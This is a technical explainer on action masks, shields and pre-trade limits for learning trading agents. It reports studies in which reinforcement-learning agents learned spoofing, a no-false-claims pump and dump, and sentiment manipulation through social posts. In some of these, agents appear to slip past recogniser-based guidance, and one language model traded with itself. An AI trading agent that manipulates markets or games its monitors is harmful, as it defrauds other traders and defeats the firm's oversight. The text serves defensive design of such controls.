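# Action masks, shields and pre-trade limits in learning trading agents

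## How a learning agent trades, and what a hard limit changes

A learning trading agent is a program that chooses orders in a financial market by a rule it has learned from data or reward. Some of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Others are language models that read the state of the market and write orders. Nobody programs their individual decisions, so a firm that runs one needs a way to keep it from sending orders that the law, an exchange's rules or the firm's own risk policy prohibits.

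The firm can subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever the agent breaks a rule, so that it learns to follow the rule. The agent can still send an order that breaks the rule. Alternatively, the firm can impose a hard limit, which is a condition that every order must meet before it is sent, regardless of the reward the agent expects from breaking it.

### The limit order book

Most stock and futures exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, which is a list of the orders waiting to trade. A limit order names a quantity and the worst price its sender will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody on the other side will trade at that price. The waiting buy orders are bids and the waiting sell orders are asks. Depth is the quantity waiting at or near a price. Here is a small book for one stock, with prices in dollars that move in steps ("ticks") of one cent:

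| Price | Shares bid | Shares asked |
|---|---|---|
| 100.02 | | 500 |
| 100.01 | | 300 |
| 100.00 | 400 | |
| 99.99 | 600 | |

The best bid is 100.00, the best ask is 100.01 and the midpoint is 100.005. Traders call the best price on either side the touch. A market order trades at once at the best prices available in the book. An order to buy 400 shares takes the 300 at 100.01 and another 100 at 100.02, for an average price of 100.0125. The best ask is then 100.02. A limit order to buy 200 shares at 100.00 joins the queue behind the 400 already there, and its sender can cancel it any time before it trades.

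Other traders read the waiting orders as a sign of where the price will go next. In *TradeGauntlet*, a simulator for testing controls on trading agents, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measure the book's imbalance as (B − A)/(B + A), where B is the total quantity bid and A the total asked. In the book above, that is 200/1,800, or 0.11. If one trader adds a bid for 1,200 shares at 99.99, the imbalance rises to 0.47. In Nasdaq data for a single day in June 2012, each unit of imbalance was associated with a price rise over the next second of 0.35 half-spreads for Intel and 0.48 for Microsoft (a half-spread is half the gap between best bid and best ask). At those slopes, the extra bid would correspond to a rise of less than a tenth of a cent. For three stocks with wider spreads, the slope in the same units was close to zero. These correlations do not establish that one trader's order would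 move the price, but they explain why someone might try to move it this way.

### Observation, action, reward, policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new observation. Over many rounds, it learns a policy, a rule that turns each observation into an action or into probabilities over actions. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the agent must balance exploration (trying actions to find out what they do) against exploitation (using the best actions it knows).

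The trading agent in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), for example, observes its own holdings and open orders, plus a series of order book snapshots taken five seconds apart. One part of its action is a number between −2 and 2, which the system multiplies by 1,000 and treats as a request to sell or buy that many shares. Its reward is the percentage change in its portfolio's value since it last acted.

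What the agent learns to estimate is the long-run value of each action in each state, usually written Q:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Here r is the immediate reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. A bid that never trades earns nothing, or loses money if each message to the exchange carries a small fee. Because of the second term, it can still have a high Q if it tends to come a few steps before a sale at a better price. An agent can therefore learn to place such bids without any representation of other traders or of deceiving them.

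### Which orders are prohibited or restricted

The simplest case is the self-match, a trade in which the same account or firm is both buyer and seller. It adds to the reported volume although ownership doesn't change. A program can detect it beforehand by comparing each new order with the account's waiting orders.

Spoofing is harder. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) quotes the US Commodity Exchange Act, which defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The usual purpose is to fake demand or supply. A trader who owns shares in the stock above might display the 1,200-share bid, wait for others to raise their bids to 100.01, sell to them, and cancel the bid. Layering does the same with orders at several prices.

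The definition depends on intent, which no program can read from an order, so anyone who automates the rule has to substitute a pattern. Nandi and colleagues, for instance, raise an alert when an account trades on one side of the book while its own large order waits near the best price on the other side, and then cancels that order within three minutes of placing it, with less than a tenth filled. They add that their patterns are not a complete legal test. The sequence of events also matters. In one of Byrd's examples, a purchase, three bids just below the best price, a sale and three cancellations amount to spoofing, but the same eight actions rearranged do not.

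In a pump and dump, a trader who owns a security drives up its price, traditionally by spreading false or exaggerated claims about it, and then sells. Exchanges and firms also restrict some orders regardless of the trader's motive: orders too large for the account or the market, orders priced far from the current price (often typing or programming errors), and streams of orders and cancellations heavy enough to burden the exchange's systems.

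### Why a penalty does not prevent an order

Suppose an agent gains 12 from a prohibited order, and keeps the gain whatever happens. A supervisor catches the order with probability 0.1 and fines the agent 100. The expected gain is

12 − 0.1 × 100 = 2

and an agent that maximises expected reward will send the order. Raising the fine to 130 turns the 2 into −1, but this does not settle the matter. The agent has to learn about the fine from experience, and the chance that it sends ten such orders without meeting the fine once is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35 per cent. On a day when the order is worth 16, the expected gain is positive again. And an agent that is still exploring sends some orders it expects to lose on. Under one common method, Boltzmann exploration, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to its Q. An agent choosing between this order, at −1, and doing nothing,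 at 0, would then send the order 27 per cent of the time.

If a program can check the rule, a developer who penalises the agent during training can catch every breach, which the supervisor cannot. The expected gain then falls to 12 − 100 = −88, and most agents would largely stop placing the order. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still class this as a soft constraint, because the agent can break the rule while it learns and nothing guarantees its behaviour afterwards in situations unlike its training. The same program can also recognise the order before it is sent, and rejecting it then is safer than penalising it in training. Penalties are still useful alongside hard limits. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments with a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, agents trained better when they also lost reward each time the safety check intervened.

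With language models, too, discouraging an action can make it rarer without preventing it. Nandi and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 to make a market in a simulated stock by quoting both a bid and an ask. It traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. When they added a one-sentence reminder about conduct to its instructions, the count fell to 2 of 30. With a check that rejected any order that would trade against the account's own orders, self-trades were impossible and the count was zero.

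Hard limits take several forms. An action mask lists the currently permitted actions and gives all others probability zero before the agent chooses. Projection lets the agent choose freely and then replaces a prohibited order with the nearest permitted one, for example by cutting its size. A shield tracks a formal rule over a sequence of orders and blocks any action after which the agent could no longer keep the rule. A gateway is a system outside the agent that all its orders pass through. A broker or exchange applies its checks there and does not need to know how the agent works.

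### What the author of a limit leaves out

A hard limit stops only what its author specified. Könighofer and colleagues state this formally for shields. A shield's guarantees hold relative to a model of the environment, so the shield cannot protect against a danger that the model omits. In trading, for example, a check can reject an order for 60 lots but pass six orders for 10 lots each. It is harder to tell whether an agent that seeks only profit would learn conduct that nobody had described to it.

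Research on this goes back at least to 2015, when Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard modelled spoofing as a learning problem in *Learning Unfair Trading*. The standard demonstration is Byrd's (2022), which used a simulated market with 1,010 programmed traders. A thousand traded on private valuations of the stock, and ten fast ones predicted short-term price moves from the order book. Byrd first added a hand-written spoofer, recorded every trader's actions in windows of twenty, and trained a neural network to tell the spoofer's windows from the rest. This recogniser made 37 errors on roughly 520,000 test windows.

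He then replaced the spoofer with a reinforcement-learning agent whose reward was trading profit minus a small amount for each message to the exchange. One version could only buy at the available price, sell, or do nothing. A second could also place bids below the market and cancel them. Two more could take the same actions as the second, but the recogniser's output, a number from 0 to 1, reduced the reward for a profitable sale in one and, in the other, lowered the probability of choosing an action that would make the recent history look like spoofing.

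| Trader | Mean daily profit ($) | Recogniser output | Result of the traders who read the book ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest script | 517 | 0.000 | −1,654 |
| Learning agent, cannot cancel | 405 | 0.000 | −1,776 |
| Spoofing script | 48,627 | 0.842 | −158,853 |
| Learning agent, all actions | 61,764 | 0.755 | −756,587 |
| Same, reward reduced | 19,987 | 0.072 | −86,130 |
| Same, choice reweighted | 21,871 | 0.043 | −83,964 |

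Nobody steered the unrestricted agent towards spoofing. It had the necessary actions and an incentive to combine them in that order, and it did so at the expense of traders who trusted the order book. The agent that could not cancel orders was in effect under a very blunt hard limit, which made spoofing impossible. It also earned less than one per cent of what the unrestricted agent earned, but much of that difference was profit from spoofing, which no firm could legitimately count as a cost of the limit.

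It is harder to judge whether the two guided agents spoof. Byrd concludes that they stay profitable without learning to do so, but he acknowledges that he measures spoofing with the same recogniser that guided them, and he warns that such guidance can inhibit only what the recogniser detects. The last column of the table gives some reason to doubt his conclusion, because the traders who read the order book lost about fifty times as much to the guided agents as to the honest script. This does not prove that the guided agents spoofed, since they had more actions than the script and could have used them legitimately. But the losses are also what one would expect if the agents had found milder spoofing that the recogniser scored low.

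The guidance is not a hard limit either, because the agent can still choose an action that the recogniser flags. In the reweighted version, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to Q × (1 − recogniser output). Suppose a spoofing action has a Q of 3 and is flagged with full confidence, while an unflagged legitimate action has a Q of 2. The agent picks the spoofing action 73 per cent of the time without guidance and 12 per cent of the time with it. Guidance gives the flagged action a weight of 1, whereas a mask would give it a weight of zero.

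All of this happened in one simulator, against ten traders whose programs made them easy to fool. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, looked for manipulation in a market model that has no order book, so spoofing is impossible. Each trade moves the price permanently, by an amount proportional to the quantity raised to the power 0.1. Ten purchases of one unit therefore move the price by ten steps, while a single trade of ten units moves it by only 1.26 steps. A trader can exploit this with a pump and dump that needs no false claims, buying in many small pieces to push the price up and then selling everything in a few large ones.

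Their agent had to begin and end with no holdings, and observed only its inventory, the time and the price. After 500 training episodes, it bought steadily for twenty steps and sold everything at the last step. Its profit depended on the price's volatility. At the highest of three volatility levels, no method, including the agent, earned a statistically significant profit. At the middle level, the agent earned a small but significant profit. It also outperformed a method that used the correct form of the market model but estimated its parameters from data, even when that method had ten times as much data. At the lowest level, that method outperformed the agent when it had the larger sample, because its estimates were then accurate enough.

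This is weaker evidence of independent discovery than Byrd's result. The reward printed in the paper is the price times the quantity bought at each step, minus a cost that grows with the square of the quantity. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of the first term, the agent traded in the opposite direction, selling first and buying back at the end. The reward formula therefore determined the direction of the trades, and possibly more about them.

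The strategy is a useful test for anyone who writes limits. Every order in it executes, so a ban on cancelling orders, which was enough to rule out spoofing in Byrd's simulator, would not affect it. A cap on order size would allow all twenty purchases. It would reduce the profit only if it was tight enough to break up the final sale, and someone concerned only with oversized orders would have no reason to set it that low.

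An agent may also be able to influence the market without placing orders. Byrd's 2025 trading agent had an enforced hard limit of 1,000 shares, long or short. The second part of its action set the tone of its social media posts, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small language model wrote the posts, and another simulated trader bought and sold based on the sentiment of such posts. The agent learned to increase its reward by manipulating the sentiment of its posts, which the limit on holdings did not restrict.

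## Blocking or correcting a single order

A program can check many limits using only the order and the current state of the account. If the agent picks from a list of actions, the developer can remove the prohibited ones with a mask. If the agent produces a quantity or a price, the program can adjust the number so that the order meets the limit, or reject the order.

### Masking a list of actions

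An agent that picks from a list usually has a neural network that gives each action a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(a) = e^(score of a) / (sum of e^(score) over all actions)

Suppose an agent trades futures contracts, counted in lots, and has room for 8 more lots under its position limit. The mask replaces the score of the one prohibited action with minus infinity before the softmax:

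| Action | Score | Probability | Masked score | Masked probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 10 lots | 2 | 0.58 | −∞ | 0 |
| Buy 5 lots | 1 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Sell 5 lots | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.19 |

Because e to the power of minus infinity is zero, the agent cannot choose to buy 10 lots. The other actions keep their relative probabilities, so buying 5 lots is still 1.65 times as likely as selling 5. Programmers often use a large negative number such as −100,000,000 instead of minus infinity, and the computer rounds its exponential to zero.

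A policy-gradient algorithm trains the agent by adjusting the scores so that actions that do better than expected become more likely. The adjustment to each score is proportional to the derivative of log P(chosen action) with respect to that score. This derivative is 1 − P for the chosen action's score and −P for each of the others. If the agent buys 5 lots, the four derivatives are 0, 0.49, −0.31 and −0.19. The first, for the 10-lot purchase, is zero because the mask has overwritten the network's score with a constant. The score the network computes for that purchase in this state has no effect on the outcome, so training does not correct it.

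The training program has to apply the same mask when it updates the policy. Without the mask, the derivatives become −0.58, 0.79, −0.13 and −0.08, and much of the adjustment falls on an action the agent could not have taken. If the 5-lot purchase loses money, the signs reverse and the update raises the score of the prohibited purchase. A missing mask also causes a problem in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that divides the new probability of each recorded action by the old one and typically stops rewarding changes once the ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. If the new probability is calculated without the mask, the ratio for the 5-lot purchase is 0.21/0.51, or about 0.42, which is outside that range before the agent has learned anything.

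### Why masks replaced penalties in games

Programmers of game-playing agents used masks for some years without explaining why masking was compatible with policy gradients. Huang and Ontañón (2020) gave a proof in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be a differentiable function of the network's parameters. In any state, the mask either leaves an action's score alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The masked gradient is therefore the true gradient of the policy the agent draws its actions from.

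They also trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game. At each step, the agent had to name the map square of the unit it wanted to command. Usually only two squares held a unit it could use, so a random pick was valid one time in 8 on a map of 16 squares and one time in 288 on a map of 576. Some agents had a mask over these picks. Others lost 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point of reward for each invalid action. The figures are averages over four training runs:

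| Squares on the map | Reward with mask | Best reward with a penalty | Reward after removing the mask | Invalid picks per game after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 100 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 256 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 576 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 150 |

On the smallest map, the lightest penalty worked as well as the mask. On the larger maps, most of the penalised agents learned to avoid invalid actions but hardly ever found the reward. A trading agent with ten actions faces a problem closer to the smallest map. One that chooses among 2 sides, 20 prices and 50 sizes has 2,000 actions, and near a position limit most of its purchases are prohibited. If trained with a penalty, it may also learn to avoid invalid actions but rarely find the reward.

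Huang and Ontañón point out that the agents still did useful work after losing the mask. For a firm, the last column matters more. A game lasted at most 200 steps, and on the three larger maps the agents spent well over half of those steps on invalid picks, so training behind a mask had not taught them the rule. An invalid pick only wastes a step in the game, but in a market it could be an unlawful order. A mask used in training therefore has to stay in place when the agent trades.

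The same experiments included agents whose updates left out the mask. They earned about as much reward as the correctly masked agents, and more on the smallest map, but their policies changed far more with each update. On the largest map, they needed 49 per cent of the training steps to reach the target, while the correctly masked agents needed 18 per cent. A developer who checks only the final reward could easily miss this bug.

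### A masked agent for currency trading

Agents that learn Q, the long-run value of each action, also need the mask when they compute training targets. The target for each estimate is the reward plus γ times the best Q in the next state. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and in the next state the best permitted action has a Q of 4 while a prohibited one has a Q of 9. The target is 4.96 with the mask and 9.91 without it. Without the mask, the agent learns to seek out states in which the action with the highest Q is prohibited. The 9 may also be meaningless, because an agent that has always had the mask when choosing actions has never tried the prohibited action in that state.

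Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, applies the mask both when the agent chooses and when it computes these targets. The agent trades one currency pair on hourly prices, with positions of up to 30 times its capital, and must keep a deposit (margin) against them. It has ten actions:

| Action | When the mask permits it |
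|---|---|
| Hold | Always |
| Open a long or a short position | No open position, enough free margin |
| Add to a long or short position (four actions) | A position on that side, fewer additions than the cap, enough free margin |
| Reduce or close | Any open position |
| Reverse | An open position, enough margin for the opposite side |

The simulator recomputes the mask at every step, and the training program stores it with that step's record. If a prohibited action still reaches the simulated market, the program replaces it with "hold" and records a violation. A second check, on margin and leverage, works the same way. However, "hold" can be a poor substitute. If an agent proposes to reverse its position without enough margin for the new side, "close" would be nearer to its proposal than "hold", which keeps the old position open.

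The ten-action agent gained 57 per cent over three years of euro-dollar prices, compared with 33 per cent for the three-action version. Its largest fall from a peak was 2.3 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent. Saidd trained each version once, tested it on the same prices it had trained on, and used a mask in both. The results therefore show that such a design can run, but not whether the mask helps or hurts the trading.

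### Correcting a size or a price

Projection suits agents that output a number of shares or a price instead of picking from a list. To keep an order below a share α of recent market volume V, the program sends

size = min(requested size, α × V)

With a cap of 10 per cent and 5,000 shares traded, an order for 800 becomes an order for 500. To keep a sell order from going too far below the best bid, with a band of width β, it sends

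price = max(requested price, best bid × (1 − β))

If the bid is 100.00 and the band is 0.5 per cent, a sell limit of 98.00 becomes 99.50. *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits* (Borjigin and He, 2025) uses both corrections in an agent that sells a large holding on two simulated exchanges.

The program also has to round in the right direction. With a bid of 101.10, the lowest permitted price is 100.5945. The nearest cent, 100.59, is outside the band, so the program must round up to 100.60. It must round sizes down. If the exchange accepts only multiples of 100 shares and the cap leaves room for 60, the only permitted size is zero. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors of this kind often left their projection without a solution, and they recommend keeping a fallback action ready.

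A corrected order may also do something the agent did not plan. The sell order at 98.00 would have traded with every bid down to that price. At 99.50, it trades only with the bids down to 99.50, and any remainder waits in the book as a live order. An agent might also buy 800 shares of one stock and sell 800 of a similar one as a hedge. If the program cuts the purchase to 500 and leaves the sale unchanged, the agent has an unhedged short position of 300 shares, so the program has to correct related orders together.

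A firm may prefer to reject some orders rather than correct them. A sell limit 2 per cent below the bid could mean that the agent's price feed has failed or that a program has misplaced a digit. Projection turns it into a plausible order that nobody intended and hides the fault. One reasonable policy is to correct small excesses, reject large ones and log both. Rejection also suits language models that write orders as free text. They do not score a fixed list of orders, so it is simpler to check the finished order, as Nandi and colleagues did with their self-trade check.

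### Masking a continuous quantity

A mask can also work on a continuous range. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues developed three such masks in *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024). The generator mask rescales the agent's whole output range to fit the permitted range. Suppose the agent can ask for 0 to 1,000 shares and the limit is 500. The mask turns a request for 800 into 400 and a request for 300 into 150, whereas projection would send 500 and 300. The ray mask moves each output along a straight line towards the centre of the permitted set. The distributional mask cuts off the agent's probability distribution at the edge of the permitted set, which is the closest equivalent to masking a list.

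With rescaling, the same output means a different order whenever the limits change. If an agent may sell up to 1,000 shares but buy only 500, the middle of its permitted range is a sale of 250. An output that meant "do nothing" under symmetric limits now means selling 250 shares. The agent can learn to adjust for this only if its observations include the current limits.

The distributional mask avoids this problem but is slow to compute when the action has many dimensions. For a simulated walking robot with six action dimensions, it made the computation about 170 times slower, compared with 2.7 times for the ray mask and 1.6 times for the generator mask. Stolz and colleagues also omit a gradient term that they cannot compute efficiently, and they suspect that this slows learning. Omitting the term resembles the mistake of updating a policy without its mask. Both difficulties are smaller for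 an agent that chooses only an order size, because a one-dimensional distribution is easy to cut off exactly.

All three masks require a permitted set without gaps (formally, a convex set). A rule that an order must be either zero or at least 100 shares breaks this condition, so a developer would need to add a separate yes-or-no decision on whether to trade.

### Which method trains a better agent

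Krasowski and colleagues compared masking and projection with replacement, in which the program swaps a prohibited action for a permitted one that need not resemble it. The substitute can be chosen at random or fixed in advance. On a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each, all the methods prevented every violation, while agents without them were still breaking limits at the end of training. Random replacement produced the highest average reward. The researchers advise against projection unless the developer already has the formulas for it, because it was harder to implement and had to intervene more often.

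Their continuous mask was a simple one, however. It could handle only box-shaped permitted sets with the same centre as the full range. The more flexible masks of Stolz and colleagues did better against replacement:

| Task | No limit built in | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering round an obstacle | −71 | −60 | −20 | 19 |
| Quadrotor, two dimensions | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
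| Quadrotor, three dimensions | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Walking robot with a power cap | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 |

They suggest, based on the first three tasks, that masks work better than replacement when the permitted set is not too small a part of the full range. The permitted set was 70 per cent of the range in the obstacle task and about a quarter for the quadrotors. But it was only about 8 per cent for the walking robot, where masks had their largest advantage, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

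None of these tasks involves a market, and sending a random permitted order to a market would be strange. In trading, the natural replacement for a blocked order is to send nothing. The studies still show that methods that enforce a limit equally well can produce very different agents, so a firm should compare the methods in its own simulator.

### Learning from the wrong order

When a program corrects an order, the training record can contain the order that the agent proposed or the one that the program sent. Suppose that buying x shares earns 0.04x − 0.00004x² dollars, where the squared term accounts for larger orders pushing the price further against the agent. The best size is 500, which earns $10, while 1,200 shares would lose $9.60. If the cap is 500 and the agent proposes 1,200, the program sends 500 and the agent earns $10. If the record is "1,200 shares, $10", every proposal above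 500 looks as good as 500. On a busier day, when the cap rises to 1,500, the agent may propose 1,200 again, and the program will send the full order.

Recording the order that the program sent corrects this mistake but can create another, because PPO and similar algorithms assume that each recorded action came from the current policy, and the corrected order did not. Algorithms that learn from stored records of any behaviour, such as Q-learning, can use corrected orders. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that learning from the executed action helped agents under projection but harmed those under replacement. They think this is because replacement usually moves the action further from anything the policy would have chosen.

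Recording the proposed action together with the penalty for each correction worked best. In the example above, a request for 500 still earns $10, while one for 1,200 earns $10 minus the penalty, so the agent has a reason to stay within the cap. Agents trained this way also needed the fewest corrections. The researchers caution that in other tasks the penalty might need careful tuning, or might fail because the agent finds a way to exploit it.

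Projection also concentrates the agent's experience at the limit. If an agent requests every size between 0 and 1,000 shares equally often and the cap is 500, half its orders will be for exactly 500. In the quadrotor experiments, a few such corrections in a row could leave the agent with very few permitted actions at the next step. Similarly, a trading agent that keeps buying up to its position limit would soon be unable to buy more.

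### A position limit that counts live orders

A position limit has to include orders that have not traded yet. The worst-case position is what the agent would hold if all its live orders on one side filled. For purchases, the condition is

holding + live buys + new buy ≤ limit

If an agent has a limit of 30 lots, holds 12 and has live buy orders for 10, it may order at most 30 − 12 − 10 = 8 more. A check that ignored the live orders would allow 18, and the agent could end up holding 40.

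Live sell orders do not make room for purchases, because they may never trade. They count in the condition for sales:

holding − live sells − new sell ≥ −limit

With no live sell orders, the agent could sell up to 42 lots, which would leave it 30 short.

A fill moves lots from the live buys to the holding without changing their total. If 4 of the 10 live lots trade, the holding is 16, the live buys are 6 and the room is still 8. The program has to change both numbers in one step. If another check runs after the program reduces the live buys but before it raises the holding, the room will wrongly appear to be 12. Two simultaneous purchases of 8 lots can also both pass if the program compares them with the same starting figures, although together they take the worst case to 38. The program has to check them one at a time and reserve the room for each before checking the next.

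### Late fills and stale data

Suppose the agent cancels its 10 live buys and immediately asks to buy 18. If the program treats the cancellation as complete, it will approve the order, since 12 + 18 = 30. But the cancellation takes time to reach the exchange, and other traders may fill the 10 lots first. If the new order then filled too, the agent would hold 40 lots. The program should therefore count an order as live until the exchange confirms the cancellation. If the agent asks to shrink an order, the old size should count until the exchange confirms the new one. A new order should count as soon as the program sends it, even before the exchange acknowledges it. These rules make the agent wait a little before it can reuse the room that a canceled or reduced order frees under the limit.

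Prices can also be out of date. If the last bid the program received was 100.00, it will allow a sale at 99.50. If the bid has since risen to 102.00, the lowest price inside the band is 101.49, so the order breaks the rule despite passing the check. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a program can guarantee a limit only if it observes the relevant facts within known error bounds. The program can apply this condition by checking orders against the worst plausible price. If the firm assumes that the bid cannot have risen more than 0.3 per cent since the last update, it should calculate the band from 100.30, which gives a minimum of 99.80. When the data are too old for any such assumption, the program should block new orders that depend on them.

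Saidd's simulator has no delays, partial fills or interruptions in the price feed, and the study lists these as future work. An agent trained there would first encounter them in a real market.

### When no order is permitted

A mask can fail if it prohibits every action. If it sets every score to minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero and the result is undefined. If it sets every score to −100,000,000, the scores are equal, so the softmax gives each prohibited action the same probability. In the four-action example, the agent would buy 10 lots a quarter of the time. The simplest protection is an action that the mask never removes, such as "hold" in the currency framework, together with a test that stops the agent if no actions are allowed.

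However, doing nothing is not always safe, because live orders can still fill and deadlines can pass. Suppose an agent must hold nothing at the close and can sell at most 10 lots a minute. Buying 30 lots one minute before the close satisfies the position limit, but the agent can't then sell them all in time. Krasowski and colleagues therefore count an action as safe only if a safe action exists in every state it could lead to.

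The agent can also be over a limit already, because of a late fill or because a risk manager has just lowered the limit. Suppose it holds 40 lots against a limit of 30. A check that requires the position after each order to be within 30 would reject a sale of 5, which leaves 35, so the agent could not reduce its position in small steps. Limits therefore usually permit orders that bring a position closer to zero. Saidd's mask, for example, requires free margin for adding to a position, but lets the agent reduce or close any position that exists.

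This exception needs its own limit. If the agent holds 40 lots and already has live sell orders for 30, only another 10 lots count as a reduction. Anything more could leave it short. Price and size checks still matter, because a large sale can push the price down even when it reduces a position.

Controls that block new orders usually still allow cancellations, because cancelling removes orders that might otherwise fill. An agent whose price feed has failed should be able to withdraw its quotes even when it may not send new ones. But cancelling is also the last step in spoofing. Blocking a suspicious cancellation would leave the misleading order on display and the firm exposed to a fill. Stopping the agent from placing such an order is safer, but a program cannot recognise one without looking at the orders around it.

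## Prohibiting sequences of orders

An agent that cancels a 30-lot bid may simply have changed its plan if it sold nothing while the bid was on display, but if it sold 5 lots a minute before cancelling, the cancellation may complete a spoof. The agent's holdings, its live orders and the order book can be identical in the two cases, so a check on single orders cannot distinguish them, and the program needs a record of earlier orders and trades.

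A program that checks sequences often needs to store very little. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. To check that the two roads never have green at once, a program needs only the current lights. To check that both roads have red before green passes from one to the other, it must also store which road, if either, had green just before. Three states are enough: green for the highway, green for the farm road, and red for both.

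A comparable rule for a trading agent might read:

*If a displayed order of at least three times normal depth is live when the agent's order on the other side fills, the agent may not cancel the display for W seconds.*

Normal depth is the typical quantity at the best bid and ask. If it is 10 lots, the rule applies to orders of 30 lots or more. The multiple of three comes from the alert that Nandi and colleagues use for a single large order. Their three-minute window starts when the agent places the display, whereas this rule's window starts at the fill. An agent that follows the rule with W = 180 therefore cannot trigger that alert, because the display is more than 180 seconds old by the time the agent may cancel it after a fill.

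### States and transitions

A finite automaton is a list of states and a table of the events that lead from one state to another. In this example, the agent can submit or cancel the display, the market can fill the display or the order on the other side, and a clock marks each second. Whoever writes the rule must also settle some details that the sentence leaves open. Here, a partial fill on the other side counts as a fill, the display's size is measured at submission, and shrinking or repricing the display counts as cancelling it.

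| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| None (no display in the book) | Agent submits a display | Free |
| Free (agent may cancel) | Agent cancels, or the display fills completely | None |
| Free | Order on the other side fills | Locked, W seconds left |
| Locked, k seconds left | A second passes | Locked, k − 1 left (Free if k was 1) |
| Locked | Order on the other side fills again | Locked, W seconds left |
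| Locked | The display fills completely | None |
| Locked | Agent cancels | Violation |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged, and no event leads out of Violation. With one locked state for each value of k, the automaton has W + 3 states, or 183 for W = 180. The program runs a separate copy for each large order, so a fill that locks one large order does not lock another that the agent places later.

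Suppose W is 180 seconds and the agent displays its bid at 10:00:00. It sells 2 lots at 10:00:20, which locks the bid until 10:03:20. At 10:01:20 it sells 3 more, which restarts the 180-second lock. The agent may cancel the bid from 10:04:20.

### The same rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic describes how true-or-false statements change from one step to the next. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The other symbols are ordinary logic: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then". Let each step last one second, with the market moving first and the agent second. For a given display, *live* means that it is in the book, *fill* that an order on the other side fills, and *cancel* that the agent cancels the display. With W = 3, the rule is

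G( (live ∧ fill) → (¬cancel ∧ X ¬cancel ∧ XX ¬cancel) )

Under this formula, whenever the display is live and the other side fills, the agent does not cancel at that step or the next two. For W = 180, the formula has 180 such no-cancel terms, which a program can generate. Signal temporal logic is more convenient here because it handles real-valued quantities and time limits directly. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce rules of this kind throughout training, though in simulations of robots.

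The cancellation rule is a safety formula. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a formula for which every violating run of events has a finite beginning after which nothing can repair the breach. Every safety formula has an automaton that recognises those beginnings, so a program can turn the formula into a table like the one above. "The agent must sell its holding by 16:00" is a safety formula, but "the agent must eventually sell its holding" is not, because a later sale could always satisfy it.

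A developer can also use the automaton to compute a penalty. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts violations into penalties that the agent learns to reduce. The agent can still send the prohibited cancellation, so the penalty is not a hard limit.

### Working backwards from a violation

The cancellation rule would be simple to enforce on its own, by blocking the cancellation while the display is locked. It becomes difficult to enforce when another rule requires the cancellation.

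Suppose the agent's position limit is 30 lots, long or short, and falls to 10 lots at 15:50. The limit applies to the worst-case position, which counts live orders. The agent holds nothing and has a live 30-lot bid and a live 5-lot sell order. The bid must be gone by 15:50, because otherwise the agent would have to be short 20 lots to keep its worst case at 10 long, and that would break the limit on the short side. But if the sell order fills at 15:49:00, the cancellation rule with W = 180 prevents the agent from cancelling the bid until 15:52:00, so at 15:50 it has to break either that rule or the position limit.

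Shield synthesis finds such traps automatically by treating trading as a game between the agent and the market. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that synthesis divides the variables into those that the environment sets and those that the system sets. Here the agent controls submissions and cancellations, and the market controls fills. Treating the market as an opponent makes the result hold for every possible series of fills.

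A state of the game combines the automaton's state with the agent's holding, its live orders and the time left until 15:50. The synthesis program marks every state that breaks a rule. It then marks every state in which the market can make a move that leads to a marked state whatever the agent does in reply, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The unmarked states are the winning region. The shield permits an action only if the agent stays in that region whatever the market does next.

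The table shows the result for W = 3, with each state taken just after the agent's move. The result assumes that the agent can sell the unwanted lots immediately if the bid itself fills.

| Seconds until the limit falls | Bid and sell order both live | Bid alone, locked | Bid alone, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| 1 | Lost | Lost | Safe |
| 2 | Lost | Lost if the lock covers the next two moves | Safe |
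| 3 | Lost | Safe | Safe |
| 4 or more | Safe | Safe | Safe |

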